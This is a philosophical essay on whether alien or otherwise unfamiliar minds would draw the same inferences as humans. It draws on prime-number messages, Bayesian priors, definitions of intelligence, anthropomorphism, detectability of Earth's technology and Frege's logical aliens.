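# Would Alien Minds Reason as We Do? Anthropomorphic Assumptions about Intelligent Observers

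## What it means to share a mode of inference

People who think about extraterrestrials, or about any intelligence very unlike their own, often assume that a mind at least as capable as a human one would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Many proposals for interstellar messages rely on this assumption, and similar ones appear in animal psychology and philosophy. Critics call it anthropomorphic because it attributes human habits of thought to an unknown mind. Defenders reply that logic, arithmetic and physics are the same everywhere, which leaves capable minds little room to differ. Judging between these views requires knowing what two minds would need to have in common to share a mode of inference, and an example from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence illustrates most of these requirements.

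### Five numbers sent into space

Suppose someone transmits bursts of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 radio pulses towards a distant star, sure that any intelligent receiver will recognise the prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). The idea dates from the beginnings of the modern search for alien signals, when *Searching for Interstellar Communications* (Cocconi and Morrison, 1959) suggested that a signal might contain prime-numbered groups of pulses "for indisputable identification as an artificial signal". The first page of the message that Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas designed for a 1999 transmission lists the primes from 2 to 89, according to the blog The Universe of Discourse. In the film *Contact*, aliens send the first hundred primes. Explaining that scene, the mathematics magazine Plus calls the indivisibility of primes a universal truth that "any other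 creatures of comparable or greater intelligence" should know.

The sender's certainty rests on at least five assumptions about the receiver:

- It registers the pulses as separate things and counts them.
- It has the concept of a prime number, with the same boundaries as ours.
- It goes from five numbers to a general rule, and picks "the primes" ahead of other rules that fit.
- It concludes that a mind produced the pattern, and not some natural process.
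- It finds the pattern worth its attention.

In *Mathematical SETIbacks*, the philosopher Jennifer Whyte grants that a theorem true on Earth is true everywhere, but points out that a message works only if the receiver has the concept the sender relied on, and that concepts develop over time. Euclid's definition of a prime, for example, leaves open whether 1 is prime. Mathematicians eventually excluded it for convenience. If 1 were prime, 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a single prime factorisation would need clumsier wording. The present definition became universal only in the early twentieth century.

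Whyte then imagines a planet of people like us except in their history of mathematics. Their ancient mathematicians noticed pairs such as 11 and 13, or 17 and 19, before they had a word for primes in general, and they reserved the word "prime" for members of such pairs. On that planet 23 does not count as prime. Neither does 2, so the first burst of the message would look out of place. Whyte claims only that this is possible, and the imagined people can still work out which numbers divide which. This modest example shows that great intelligence and a shared arithmetic would not by themselves guarantee the shared concept. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, wonders whether aliens might care more about numbers with unusually many divisors, which the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan and an early computer program both discovered. Chaitin answers "Not sure!"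 when asked whether the primes would reappear if the history of mathematics ran again.

Inferring a rule from five numbers has a different weakness, which is that more than one rule can fit them. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order, so 4 has five partitions: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 partitions respectively. The next total is 15, according to *A000041* in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A receiver whose mathematics grew out of dividing up heaps of things could reasonably read the message as partition numbers and expect 15 when the sender means 13, the next prime.

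One more burst would tell the two sequences apart, but other rules would still fit the longer message. "The primes up to 89, and zeros from then on" fits the whole of Dutil and Dumas's list, and people reject it only because it seems contrived. The sender has to hope that the receiver finds the same rules contrived. Making the message longer also cannot give the receiver a concept it lacks.

The usual defence is to narrow the field of receivers. *Counting on Beauty* (2008), a paper on universal principles for interstellar communication, argues that senders can ignore most possible aliens, because only those who build radio or laser transmitters can take part, and that such builders will think enough like us for us to understand them. The restriction is sensible, but how well it supports the claim of similar thinking depends on what radio engineering requires. It surely requires measurement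 and a good deal of arithmetic, but less obviously an interest in primes.

### Norms, processes and modes

To multiply 17 by 24, one person adds 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. Another doubles 24 four times (48, 96, 192, 384) to get sixteen 24s, then adds one more 24. Both get 408.

An *inference process* is the series of steps a mind goes through to reach a conclusion. A *norm of inference* is a standard for judging whether a conclusion is drawn well or badly, whatever process produced it. The two people above use different processes but are subject to the same norm, since 408 is the right answer for both. The right answer doesn't show which process someone used, but a mistake can. If each forgets the last addition, the person who split 24 into 20 and 4 gets 340, and the person who doubled gets 384. Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is correct can ignore the process, but someone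 trying to predict another mind's mistakes, its speed, or what it will do when it runs short of memory has to consider it.

Norms of inference may also differ. In its entry on the "law of small numbers", a warning by the mathematician Richard Guy, the reference site PrimePages advises readers not to believe that a pattern continues merely because it holds for every number checked so far, and to look for a proof or at least an informal argument. This is good advice for a number theorist, but a radio astronomer would be wrong to insist on proof before taking an interest in 2, 3, 5, 7, 11. An alien who declined to extrapolate from five bursts might therefore be applying a norm that humans respect but that most would relax in this case.

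A *mode of inference* is a way of getting from what one has to a conclusion. Several matter here:

- *Deduction* draws conclusions that cannot be false if the premises are true. Neither 2 nor 3 divides 11, and any factorisation of 11 would need a factor smaller than 4, so 11 is prime.
- *Induction*, or generalising from cases, goes beyond what the premises guarantee. The move from five bursts to "this is a list of primes" is inductive, and it can fail even when the count is perfect.
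- A *rule of thumb* is a shortcut that works often enough to be worth having, such as "if a radio source seems orderly, suspect a sender".
- *Choice of action* goes from beliefs and wants to something to do: answer the message, say, or keep quiet.

People who predict what aliens would think usually also predict what they would do. Choosing an action is not strictly inference, and predicting it requires extra premises about what the aliens want. A mind could share some of these modes with us and lack others. One receiver might check divisors flawlessly but never guess at the next burst. Another might generalise much as we do but use rules of thumb suited to a planet where weather produces orderly radio noise. A third might agree with us about everything in the message but stay silent out of fear. "They would reason as we do" therefore combines several claims, and evidence for one of them (that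 aliens would accept our proofs, for instance) does not carry over to the others.

### A norm for learning from evidence

For induction there is a widely accepted norm that takes the form of an equation. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation, states it in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the prior odds compare the priors of two rival hypotheses. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The posterior odds are the odds the reasoner should hold after seeing the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Evidence that all the competing hypotheses predict equally well leaves their odds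 unchanged.

Suppose the two hypotheses about the message are the primes and the partition numbers. Both predict 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the first five bursts don't change the odds between them. A very faint sixth burst then arrives, and the receiver counts 13 pulses. Suppose its equipment reads a true 13 correctly eight times in ten and misreads a true 15 as 13 one time in ten. The likelihood ratio in favour of the primes is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. A receiver that began with odds of 1 to 4 for the primes ends at 8 × 1/4 = 2, or 2 to 1 in their favour. A receiver from a culture deeply familiar with partitions, which began at 1 to 40, ends at 8 × 1/40 = 1/5, or 5 to 1 against the primes.

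Both receivers have applied the rule correctly to the same evidence, with the same opinion of their equipment, yet they disagree about what they are looking at. Minds that share a norm of inference can reach opposite conclusions because Bayes' rule requires a prior but does not supply one. The rule also does not specify how to compute the answer, so a mind could arrive at the right odds without multiplying anything, much as one can reach 408 by doubling.

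### Architecture and intelligence

The *architecture* of a mind is its parts, including its memory and senses, and how they are connected. Architecture limits which processes a mind can run. The doubling method requires holding 384 in memory before adding the last 24, so a creature that could keep only two-digit numbers in mind would have to write things down or find another method. Similarly, a being whose hearing blurred each burst of pulses into a single sound might know a lot of number theory and still never think to count them.

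*Intelligence* is harder to define. This report follows *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky 1985), by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. He takes it to mean "the ability to solve hard problems", of the sort a species must solve to build spaceships and long-distance communication systems. Minsky, who goes on to argue that shared constraints would lead aliens to our arithmetic, considers an objection from an imagined critic, who asks for whom the problems must be hard. Coral animals build on a larger scale than the Pyramids, and a definition that excludes them may be human chauvinism. Minsky answers that intelligence is distinguished by speed and the ability to take on new kinds of problem. Birds can fly because evolution spent something like a trillion bird-years on the problem, not because any bird discovered how, whereas people solved it in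 hundreds of person-years.

Others define intelligence differently. In *What is intelligence?*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2011) notes that a leading textbook considers eight definitions and that the researchers Legg and Hutter list more than seventy. Omohundro defines intelligence as solving problems "using limited resources", because many tasks become easy with unlimited computation. Jill Tarter, who long worked at the SETI Institute, adopted a purely practical definition, quoted by Whyte, that intelligence is "the ability to build a transmitter". This suits a radio search, which can detect transmitters, but it excludes a species of superb mathematicians with no interest in radio.

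The biologist Slijepcevic (2020) takes the broadest view of intelligence. In *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning*, Slijepcevic challenges the assumption, common in cosmological arguments about why the universe permits observers, that a true observer needs at least human-type intelligence. Slijepcevic holds that all organisms are cognitive agents and that the observing capacities of bacteria and humans do not differ fundamentally. If "intelligent" includes bacteria, then "any intelligent observer would infer what we infer" is false, because no bacterium infers anything about primes. Minsky's narrower sense is preferable here because it leaves the matter open. It describes what a mind can get done but not how, so calling a mind intelligent does not settle in advance whether its reasoning steps or priors resemble ours.

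### Two opposite errors

*Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human traits to something that may lack them. In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, the philosophers Andrews and Huss (2014) named the opposite error *anthropectomy*, from the Greek for "human" and "cutting out". It is the denial of a human-like trait to something that may have it. According to Dewey's *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors*, an anthropomorphic error involves a false claim that humans and some other kind of creature share a quality, while an anthropectic error involves a false claim that they do not. A bias in either direction is a tendency to commit one error more often than the other.

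In the prime-number case, the anthropomorphic error is to send a message expecting aliens to recognise the primes when they won't, which wastes the message. The anthropectic error is to send nothing, or to ignore an incoming list of primes, on the assumption that aliens could not possibly think in such terms. The claim that aliens reason differently from us can be just as wrong as the claim that they reason as we do, and it needs evidence just as much, even if it seems more modest. Researchers on animal minds have argued at length over which error to guard against. Andrews and Huss conclude that psychologists' habit of preferring false negatives to false positives does not justify treating anthropomorphism as the worse error. Dewey likewise finds no good reason for a researcher working alone to favour either side.

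That evidence is hard to get. Dewey uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's phrase "black-box inferences" for what psychologists do when they observe an animal's inputs and outputs and then propose what happens in between. Usually more than one proposal fits. If a distant transmitter answered our five bursts with 13, 17 and 19, its builders might have tested each number for divisors, crossed out multiples on a long list, or looked the answer up in a table their ancestors compiled.

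Whether a mind at least as intelligent as ours would reason as we do is a separate question from whether we could tell how it reasons or predict what it would think. Aliens might reason exactly like people and still send signals that nobody on Earth can interpret. They might also reason very differently from us and be easy to predict. For example, if we knew that they look for partitions everywhere, we would know that they expect 15 after 11.

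## From "at least as intelligent as us" to what an observer would conclude

Suppose an astronomer on a planet of another star turns a very good telescope on Earth and notices patches of light on the night side. A human astronomer who saw the same thing on a distant planet would suspect that somebody there had built lamps. Anyone who expects the alien to agree is probably reasoning like this:

1. The observer is at least as intelligent as we are.
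2. So it can draw any inference that we can draw.
3. So it would draw the inference that we would draw on seeing those lights.
4. So it would reach our conclusion, that the lights are artificial.

Each "so" in the list depends on a premise that the list leaves out. The step from the first line to the second depends on what intelligence is, and the step from "can" to "would" depends on what the observer sees, which concepts it has and what it cares about. Even an observer that weighs the lights as we do might reach a different conclusion if it started with different beliefs.

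### More intelligent overall, or better at everything

The second line would follow from the first if a more intelligent mind could always do whatever a less intelligent one can. It would also follow if the observer were better than us at every kind of mental task. Otherwise, the observer could be more intelligent than us overall and still be unable to make the one inference that matters here.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that intelligence is a single quantity. They define it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are very many possible goals and environments, and nothing settles how much each should count. An alien might score 10 for geometry, 10 for memory and 2 for guessing rules from examples, while people score 6 for all three. People guess rules better than the alien however the scores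 are weighted, but which has the higher average depends on the weights. The alien averages 7.3 with equal weights, but 4.7 if guessing rules counts four times as much as each of the others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel write mainly about artificial intelligence, but they apply the point to people too. Humans pick up language easily, reason badly about abstract propositions and can't sense electric fields in water. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us. Outward familiarity means performing as we do on mental tasks, and inward familiarity means doing so by the same mechanisms. An observer that outdid us at every task could get every right answer that we can, but its mechanisms could still differ from ours.

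There is a good case on the other side. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, concerns a small-town chess player named Humman. He insists that he and a visiting International Master merely have different strengths, which no single number could sum up. A young woman named Tessa replies with Elo ratings, the numbers that chess organisations calculate from players' results. The formula for a player's expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw, is

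expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Humman gives himself a 40 per cent chance against the Master, who is rated about 2400. By the formula he would need a rating of about 2330, and he is nowhere near it.

Tessa explains that ratings work because a player who finds better moves in most positions tends to find them in most others too. If one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third. She does not claim that skill is a single quantity inside each player's head. She pictures the many small differences in skill between two players as arrows, about nine in ten of which point the same way. She adds that if "intelligence is not a single line" proved that nothing could be smarter than a person, it would also prove that people are not smarter than squirrels.

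Tessa is right that one mind can be far more capable than another even if no perfect scale exists. But the second line of the argument requires the observer to be able to draw *every* inference we can, so nine arrows in ten are not enough. People are smarter than squirrels but would be bad at remembering where a squirrel buried its nuts. Chess is also a favourable case, because all the players in a rating pool practise the same game. Nobody knows how well the arrows would line up between species that evolved on different planets to solve different problems.

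### A superior visitor that overlooks us

Some writers accept that visiting aliens would be more intelligent than people but deny that they would draw the most obvious conclusion about us. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, begin with a common argument that such aliens would be more intelligent. Intelligent beings build advanced means of transport. Our best craft orbit the Earth or travel to the Moon. Carrying travellers between planets or stars would take a more advanced intelligence than humanity has today, so aliens who arrive here must be more intelligent than we are.

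Szocik and Abylkasymova call this reasoning correct but object to assumptions that people often add to it. One is that a more developed intelligence contains ours, perhaps as an earlier stage, and must therefore understand it. Another is that the aliens must recognise us as intelligent, whether or not they understand how we think. Szocik and Abylkasymova infer that visitors who neither understood our intelligence nor recognised it would not see our artefacts as made by intelligent beings "or by any living beings". The same would apply to everything that people hope is universal, including numbers, equations, physical formulas and art.

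Szocik and Abylkasymova's main illustration is a comparison with fish. Most people don't regard fish as intelligent in anything like the human way, though fish might be no less intelligent than we are on a scale we did not invent. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, because a fish's brain prevents it from doing certain things we consider essential to intelligence, whereas ours is developed enough to do them. But they ask us to imagine that our brains look to the visitors as fish brains look to us.

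They also offer reasons why such a gap might exist. They argue that human intelligence evolved to compensate for our lack of claws, armour and other natural tools. Aliens might solve with their bodies the problems that we solve by thinking, and so might not see our thinking as intelligence. Szocik and Abylkasymova also draw on the idea from feminist philosophy that a person's understanding of the world depends on their social position. We know neither the aliens' biology nor their society.

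Szocik and Abylkasymova consider this scenario better for humanity, on the whole, than one in which the visitors recognise us as intelligent. Visitors who did not think us intelligent would have no reason to fear us as rivals, so they would not launch the first strike that the "dark forest" argument predicts. They might even protect us as living things, much as space agencies try not to contaminate other worlds. But they might also kill people by accident when they land, noticing us no more than we notice insects on a road. In a darker version, they destroy all life they find in case it later becomes intelligent. Szocik and Abylkasymova conclude that, as a precaution, we should do everything we can to avoid detection.

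The argument's problems start with its opening premises. Aliens may have better spacecraft only because they have had longer to develop them. The engineers who sent people to the Moon inherited far more knowledge than the shipwrights of the fifteenth century, but their brains were no better. Visitors with a head start of a million years might be no cleverer than we are.

The fish analogy also supports less than Szocik and Abylkasymova conclude from it. People with a low opinion of fish intelligence can still recognise a fish, and biologists study what fish can learn. People who know about ants can also tell that ants built an anthill, even if they consider ants mindless. Visitors with a low opinion of human intelligence could therefore still see that living things had built our cities. "Recognising someone as intelligent" can mean noticing what they are able to do or being willing to call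 them intelligent. The visitors might not be willing to call us intelligent and still correctly predict that people would answer a radio message.

The comparison also poses a problem for the hopeful predictions, because people deliberately catch fish by the netful without fearing them as rivals. Szocik and Abylkasymova avoid this problem by assuming that nothing on Earth would attract the visitors, which is a separate claim about what the visitors want.

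Szocik and Abylkasymova say that we should acknowledge "total ignorance" about whether aliens perceive the universe as we do, but elsewhere they put the odds "very high" that aliens are completely different from humans and that communication is impossible. Total ignorance does not support high odds either way, and they grant that there are strong arguments for similar problem-solving mechanisms in any intelligence. They also suggest that aliens might never develop anything like modern science, which is hard to reconcile with aliens who build starships.

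The scenario is still possible, however, so it does not follow that a more intelligent observer must recognise us. An observer may be able to work out what people are like without ever doing so.

### Evidence, concepts and a reason to ask

To use its ability, an observer first needs the evidence. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away Earth's technology would be detectable to someone with instruments like ours. Allowing an hour of observation with the best radio receiver expected in the near future, they found these maximum distances:

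| Source of the signal | Distance in light years |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, of the kind once sent from the Arecibo telescope | 12,000 |
| NASA's network for talking to its spacecraft | 65 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| The transmitter on a Voyager probe | 0.97 |

The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light years away, just too far for our phone networks to be detected. Radar can be detected up to about 12,000 light years away, but it is intermittent and points in one direction at a time, so an observer would have to be in the right place and looking at the right moment. An observer near that limit would also have to wait, because the signals have been travelling for far less than 12,000 years. Sheikh and colleagues found nothing outside the radio band, including city lights, that could be detected beyond about 12 light years. Aliens with better telescopes could see further, but the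 light reaching them would be older. An observer 500 light years away who looks at Earth today sees it as it was in the 1520s, before electric lighting.

The same point holds for humans. The astronomers of 1900 were presumably as intelligent as those of today, but they would have missed any radio message from the stars because they had no radio telescopes. Karl Jansky effectively built the first one in 1932.

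The observer also needs suitable concepts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on the alien character of language models, uses Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* to introduce the idea that another intelligence could differ from us both in what it knows and in the distinctions it uses to organise that knowledge. For example, a species that grows its houses from its own secretions, as corals do, might never have distinguished growing from building. It might describe the lights on Earth in perfect detail and correctly say that the creatures there produce them, but it would not conclude that they are "artificial", because it would have no such category. Whether it agrees with us depends on whether we require it to classify the lights as artificial or only to identify what produces them.

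Finally, the observer needs a reason to investigate, and great intelligence does not by itself make a mind curious about everything it could study. An astronomer looking for exploding stars may use software that discards every steady light, and a civilisation that has catalogued thousands of inhabited planets may no longer find them interesting.

### Two faultless observers

Suppose two observers meet all these conditions. They see the same lights, ask whether technology or nature produced them, and have the concepts needed to answer. They also share a likelihood ratio of 10,000 in favour of technology.

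The first observer began with odds of 1 to 100 in favour of technology. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 10,000, which gives 100 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 99 per cent. The second observer began with odds of 1 to 1,000,000, perhaps because it has studied many planets and found only glowing fungi and lava. The same multiplication gives odds of 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 per cent.

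Like the two receivers of the prime-number message, these observers differ only in their priors. Making either of them more intelligent would not by itself change the result, but more evidence might. If a second, independent clue also had a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the doubtful observer would move to 100 to 1 in favour, and the other to 1,000,000 to 1. Mathematicians have studied when evidence will eventually overcome different priors, and the conditions are not trivial.

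The example makes the generous assumption that the observers agree on the likelihood ratio. In practice, the ratio depends on how easily nature could have produced the lights, perhaps through processes that nobody has discovered yet. Astronomers have overlooked natural explanations before. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, recalls that in 1906 the *New York Times* announced "absolute proof" of intelligent life on Mars, based on the supposed canals. Phosphine gas looked like a sign of life with no known natural source on rocky planets, until chemists found several. Narrow-band radio signals near hydrogen's emission frequency long seemed to be a sure sign of technology, but in 2024 researchers proposed that cold hydrogen clouds could produce them.

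Kipping, an astronomer, modelled a survey of planets for one sign of life or technology, with two unknowns. The first is *f*, the fraction of planets where life produces the sign, and the second is *C*, the probability that something else produces it. The probability that any one planet shows the sign is then 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *C*). If all 25 planets in a survey show it, either life or some unknown natural process may be common, and the data alone do not distinguish between them. Assuming a perfect detector and widely spread prior probabilities for *f* and *C*, Kipping found that a survey would need at least 10,000 planets before any outcome could favour life by a factor of 10, whereas one planned space telescope would survey about 25.

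An alternative is to compare two groups of planets, where life should be much more common in one but natural causes equally common in both. With 24 planets, about a quarter of the possible outcomes would give strong evidence of life. The comparison requires knowing where life should be common and where natural causes are equally common, and an alien astronomer might disagree with us about both. Kipping allows that some signals, such as a laser that spells out π to 100 places in binary pulses, leave very little room for a natural explanation. Lights on a planet's night side are much less distinctive.

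Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, set a limit on how much researchers can doubt their knowledge of nature and still claim to have detected aliens. If researchers require odds of at least 10 to 1 before announcing aliens, they can do so only if they put the prior probability that an undiscovered natural process could explain the observation below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. An observer who puts that probability at 20 per cent will never make the announcement, no matter how good its telescope is.

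Greater knowledge could make an observer more or less likely to reach our conclusion here. A civilisation that knows more chemistry than we do may be able to rule out natural causes that we can't, but it may also know of some that we have never imagined.

Five assumptions about an observer can each seem fairly safe and yet together leave little better than an even chance that the observer meets them all. Suppose that an observer has a probability of 0.9 of meeting each of five conditions: being able to draw the inference, having the evidence, having the concepts, having a reason to ask, and starting from priors close enough to ours. If the conditions are independent, the probability of meeting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The figure of 0.9 is invented, and independence is doubtful. A species that builds telescopes probably has both the evidence and some reason to think about it, which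 would raise the result, though never above 0.9. In the worst case, where no observer fails more than one condition, the result falls to 0.5. An observer that fails a condition might still reach our conclusion another way, such as by intercepting a spacecraft.

### Predicting success without the steps

Believing that an observer is superior to us does support some predictions. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* suggests why, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player must sometimes fail to predict them. But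 as that player becomes more confident of the machine's strength, they become less sure of its next move and surer of the final result.

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 400-point advantage has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91. The weaker player can calculate this from the two ratings before the game and still find many of the moves a complete surprise.

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any given position, he would guess the same move for both players, the best he could find himself. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. He compares this to a friend driving a passenger to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict a single turn but can predict the arrival, provided the friend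 wants the passenger to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls predicting behaviour from a creature's beliefs and aims the "intentional stance".

Someone who can't predict a chess player's moves can still know something useful about the player. Suppose a weak player writes down a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make in each position, and a second machine picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The weak player's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the weak player should still expect Deep Blue to do better. If Deep Blue makes an odd move, the weak player has probably missed the reason for it, whereas an odd move by the second machine is probably just bad.

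For an alien astronomer, the equivalent of winning at chess is finding the right answer. If it wants to know what causes the lights on Earth, and has enough evidence and skill to find out, we can expect it to succeed even if we don't know how it will do so. We can also say what it will find, because we built the lamps. Similarly, we can predict its answer to 17 times 24 because we can work out the product ourselves.

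The prediction that the observer would agree with us is much weaker when we are unsure of the answer ourselves. Greater intelligence makes the observer more likely to be right, but this makes it more likely to agree with us only to the extent that we are right too. Suppose that people answer 80 per cent of some set of yes-or-no questions correctly. An observer that answers all of them correctly agrees with us on 80 per cent. If the observer is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated to ours, it agrees with us on 77 per cent, because both sides are right on 76 per cent (0.95 × 0.80) and both are wrong on 1 per cent (0.05 × 0.20). Even if it errs only where we do, agreement reaches only 85 per cent. An observer that copied our answers would agree with us every time but be right on only 80 per cent of the questions.

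### What being typical would show

Another argument might support a shared way of reasoning without relying on the aliens' superiority. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, start from the principle that we should not assume we occupy a special place in the universe. They call a creature "behaviourally sophisticated" if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, which they define purely by what the creature does. They assume that such creatures have arisen, or will arise, at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If humans were conscious and nearly all the others were not, we would be suspiciously lucky, much as if we were at the exact centre of the universe.

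Schwitzgebel's blog post *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) explains the idea with a third species that travels around with a consciousness detector. If most sophisticated species pass the test, the travellers won't be surprised when humans pass too. If one species after another fails and then humans pass, the travellers will think something extraordinary is going on. Schwitzgebel prefers this argument to the more obvious one that complex behaviour is best explained by consciousness. People do many complicated things unconsciously, such as keeping their balance while walking, and a sceptic would deny that consciousness is needed to explain the aliens' behaviour.

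We are unlikely to be almost the only conscious species, but conscious species could still be a minority of sophisticated ones. Schwitzgebel and Pober draw a comparison with poker, where a royal flush on the first draw arouses suspicion but two pairs could easily be luck. If a tenth of sophisticated species were conscious, our being among them would be no great coincidence. They therefore add a principle of symmetry, which holds that any division between conscious and unconscious species should correspond to some striking difference between them. Under this principle, we should assume that a sophisticated alien is conscious until we find such a difference. They drop this default for things designed to imitate the signs of consciousness, a category in which they include today's language models.

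The comparison with luck may fail if only conscious beings can wonder about their place in the universe, because then everyone who wonders will be conscious, however rare consciousness is. Schwitzgebel and Pober discuss a version of this objection and see that their principle is useless for their argument if "observer" already means "conscious observer", so they prefer to define observers by behaviour. This preserves the argument, but it may not convince someone who thinks we were guaranteed to be conscious from the start.

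The argument about consciousness does not carry over to inference. Even if we are not specially placed among behaviourally sophisticated creatures in how we reason, it does not follow that the others probably reason as we do. If a thousand species each reasoned in their own way, humans would be typical, yet no other species would reason like a human. The argument treats consciousness as something a species either has or lacks, so if humans are typical in being conscious, other species are conscious too, but ways of reasoning may come in any number of varieties.

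The travellers' detector has the same problem. If the travellers test a thousand species for "reasoning as humans do" and only humans pass, they have learned little about how lucky humans are, because the test was built around humans. A detector built around another species' way of reasoning might likewise pick out only that species. Schwitzgebel and Pober restrict their argument to a few special properties, since otherwise we should be astonished that so few boulders have ten fingers. They also exclude comparisons with groups we already have good reason to think differ from us in the relevant respect. They expect creatures with different cognitive structures to have different strengths and weaknesses, and suggest that aliens might be shocked by how badly people handle formal logic.

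A more modest version of the argument works better. It would be suspicious if humans were the only sophisticated species able to learn from evidence at all, and that ability seems special enough for the argument to apply. But if a species flies spacecraft and coordinates its plans over many years, that behavior is already better evidence that it can learn than our own typicality could be.

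## Whether a thinker could follow a different logic

Even if species differ widely in how they reason, it seems they would have to share deduction. It is hard to see what a mind could be thinking if it accepted the premises of the proof that 11 is prime and denied the conclusion. Philosophers use the term *logical alien* for an imagined thinker whose basic laws of logic contradict ours. Many who have examined the idea reject it, but they disagree about what is wrong with it, and how much we can learn about real minds from the rejection depends on their reasons.

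### Frege's unknown kind of madness

The German mathematician and logician Gottlob Frege raised the question in 1893, in the introduction to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, while attacking psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how human minds work. On that view, the law of identity, that every object is identical with itself, really means something like "people in 1893 cannot regard an object as different from itself". Frege replied that the law concerns what is true, not what people can think at a particular time, and that something can be true even if everyone believes it is false.

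Frege then imagined finding beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours and often led them to opposite results in practice. A believer in psychologism could only remark that each set of laws holds for those who think by it. Frege would say that we had found "a hitherto unknown type of madness". The discovery would not count against the law of identity, just as a nation that always got 17 times 24 wrong would not cast doubt on the correct answer, 408. However, Frege did not insist that all minds use the same inference process. According to *Logical aliens and where to find them* (Maksudova-Eliseeva, 2020), he allowed for beings who reach our results by induction instead of deduction.

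James Conant's *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1991) traces the idea of a logical alien to Descartes, who held that God could have made contradictions true, or made it false that twice four is eight. Descartes admitted that nobody can understand how, and compared God's power to a mountain, which we can touch but cannot put our arms around. Psychologism bases logic on the makeup of the human mind rather than on God's decision, but it still suggests that logic is a limit on *our* thinking and that a differently made mind might think what we cannot.

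### Thinking badly or not thinking at all

"Madness" could mean that these beings think badly or that they do not think, and Frege's readers disagree about which he meant. If logic is *normative* for thinking, its laws are like speed limits, and a driver who breaks a speed limit is still driving. If logic is *constitutive* of thinking, its laws are like the rules of chess, and someone who moves the pieces without regard to the rules isn't playing chess at all. Bruno, in *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us*, describes a prominent reading of Kant that takes the constitutive view. Linnebo (2003), in *Frege's Conception of Logic*, argues that Frege started out close to Kant's view of logic and gradually came to reject it.

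The strictest form of the constitutive view absurdly implies that nobody can think illogically. People contradict themselves all the time, and a mistake in reasoning is still reasoning. If illogical thought were impossible, nobody would need logic as a guide to reasoning. But the purely normative view has trouble with a being that asserts and denies everything with equal readiness, because it is unclear why its noises should count as assertions.

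A 2024 reading of Frege combines the two views by making the requirement relative to the agent. On this reading, a being can judge things to be true only if it is sensitive to the basic laws of logic and acknowledges their authority, though it may often break them. Similarly, a chess player who absent-mindedly moves a knight to the wrong square is still playing chess, as long as they accept the correction.

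Suppose an alien tells us that 91 is prime and also that 7 times 13 is 91. If it withdraws one of these claims when we put them side by side, it is a reasoner that made a mistake. If it never sees anything to withdraw, here or anywhere else, it is not trying to say what is true. On the 2024 reading, such a being might still entertain thoughts, but it does not judge them. Frege's text does not settle whether he held this view. He mentions the opinion that we must acknowledge the law of identity or give up judging altogether, but he neither disputes nor endorses it. The 2024 reading is useful for thinking about aliens because it gives observers something to look for, which is whether a being corrects itself.

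### An idea that dissolves

Conant thinks that people on both sides assume too quickly that they know what a logical alien is. He compares Frege's discussion to an onion. In the outer layers, a believer in psychologism reports beings who deny that objects are identical with themselves, and Frege asks whether they or we are right. The believer cannot allow the question, because answering it requires a standard beyond the habits of any population. For the same reason, he cannot call his own theory true and can say only that people like him cannot help believing it.

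Frege poses a dilemma for someone who holds that aliens could follow a different logic but refuses to discuss whether they or we are right. If the aliens' judgements conflict with ours, the two cannot both be true, and that is the kind of logical relation he hoped to do without. If their utterances merely differ from ours, they disagree with us no more than the moos of two cows disagree with each other, and he has described creatures that make unfamiliar noises rather than a different logic.

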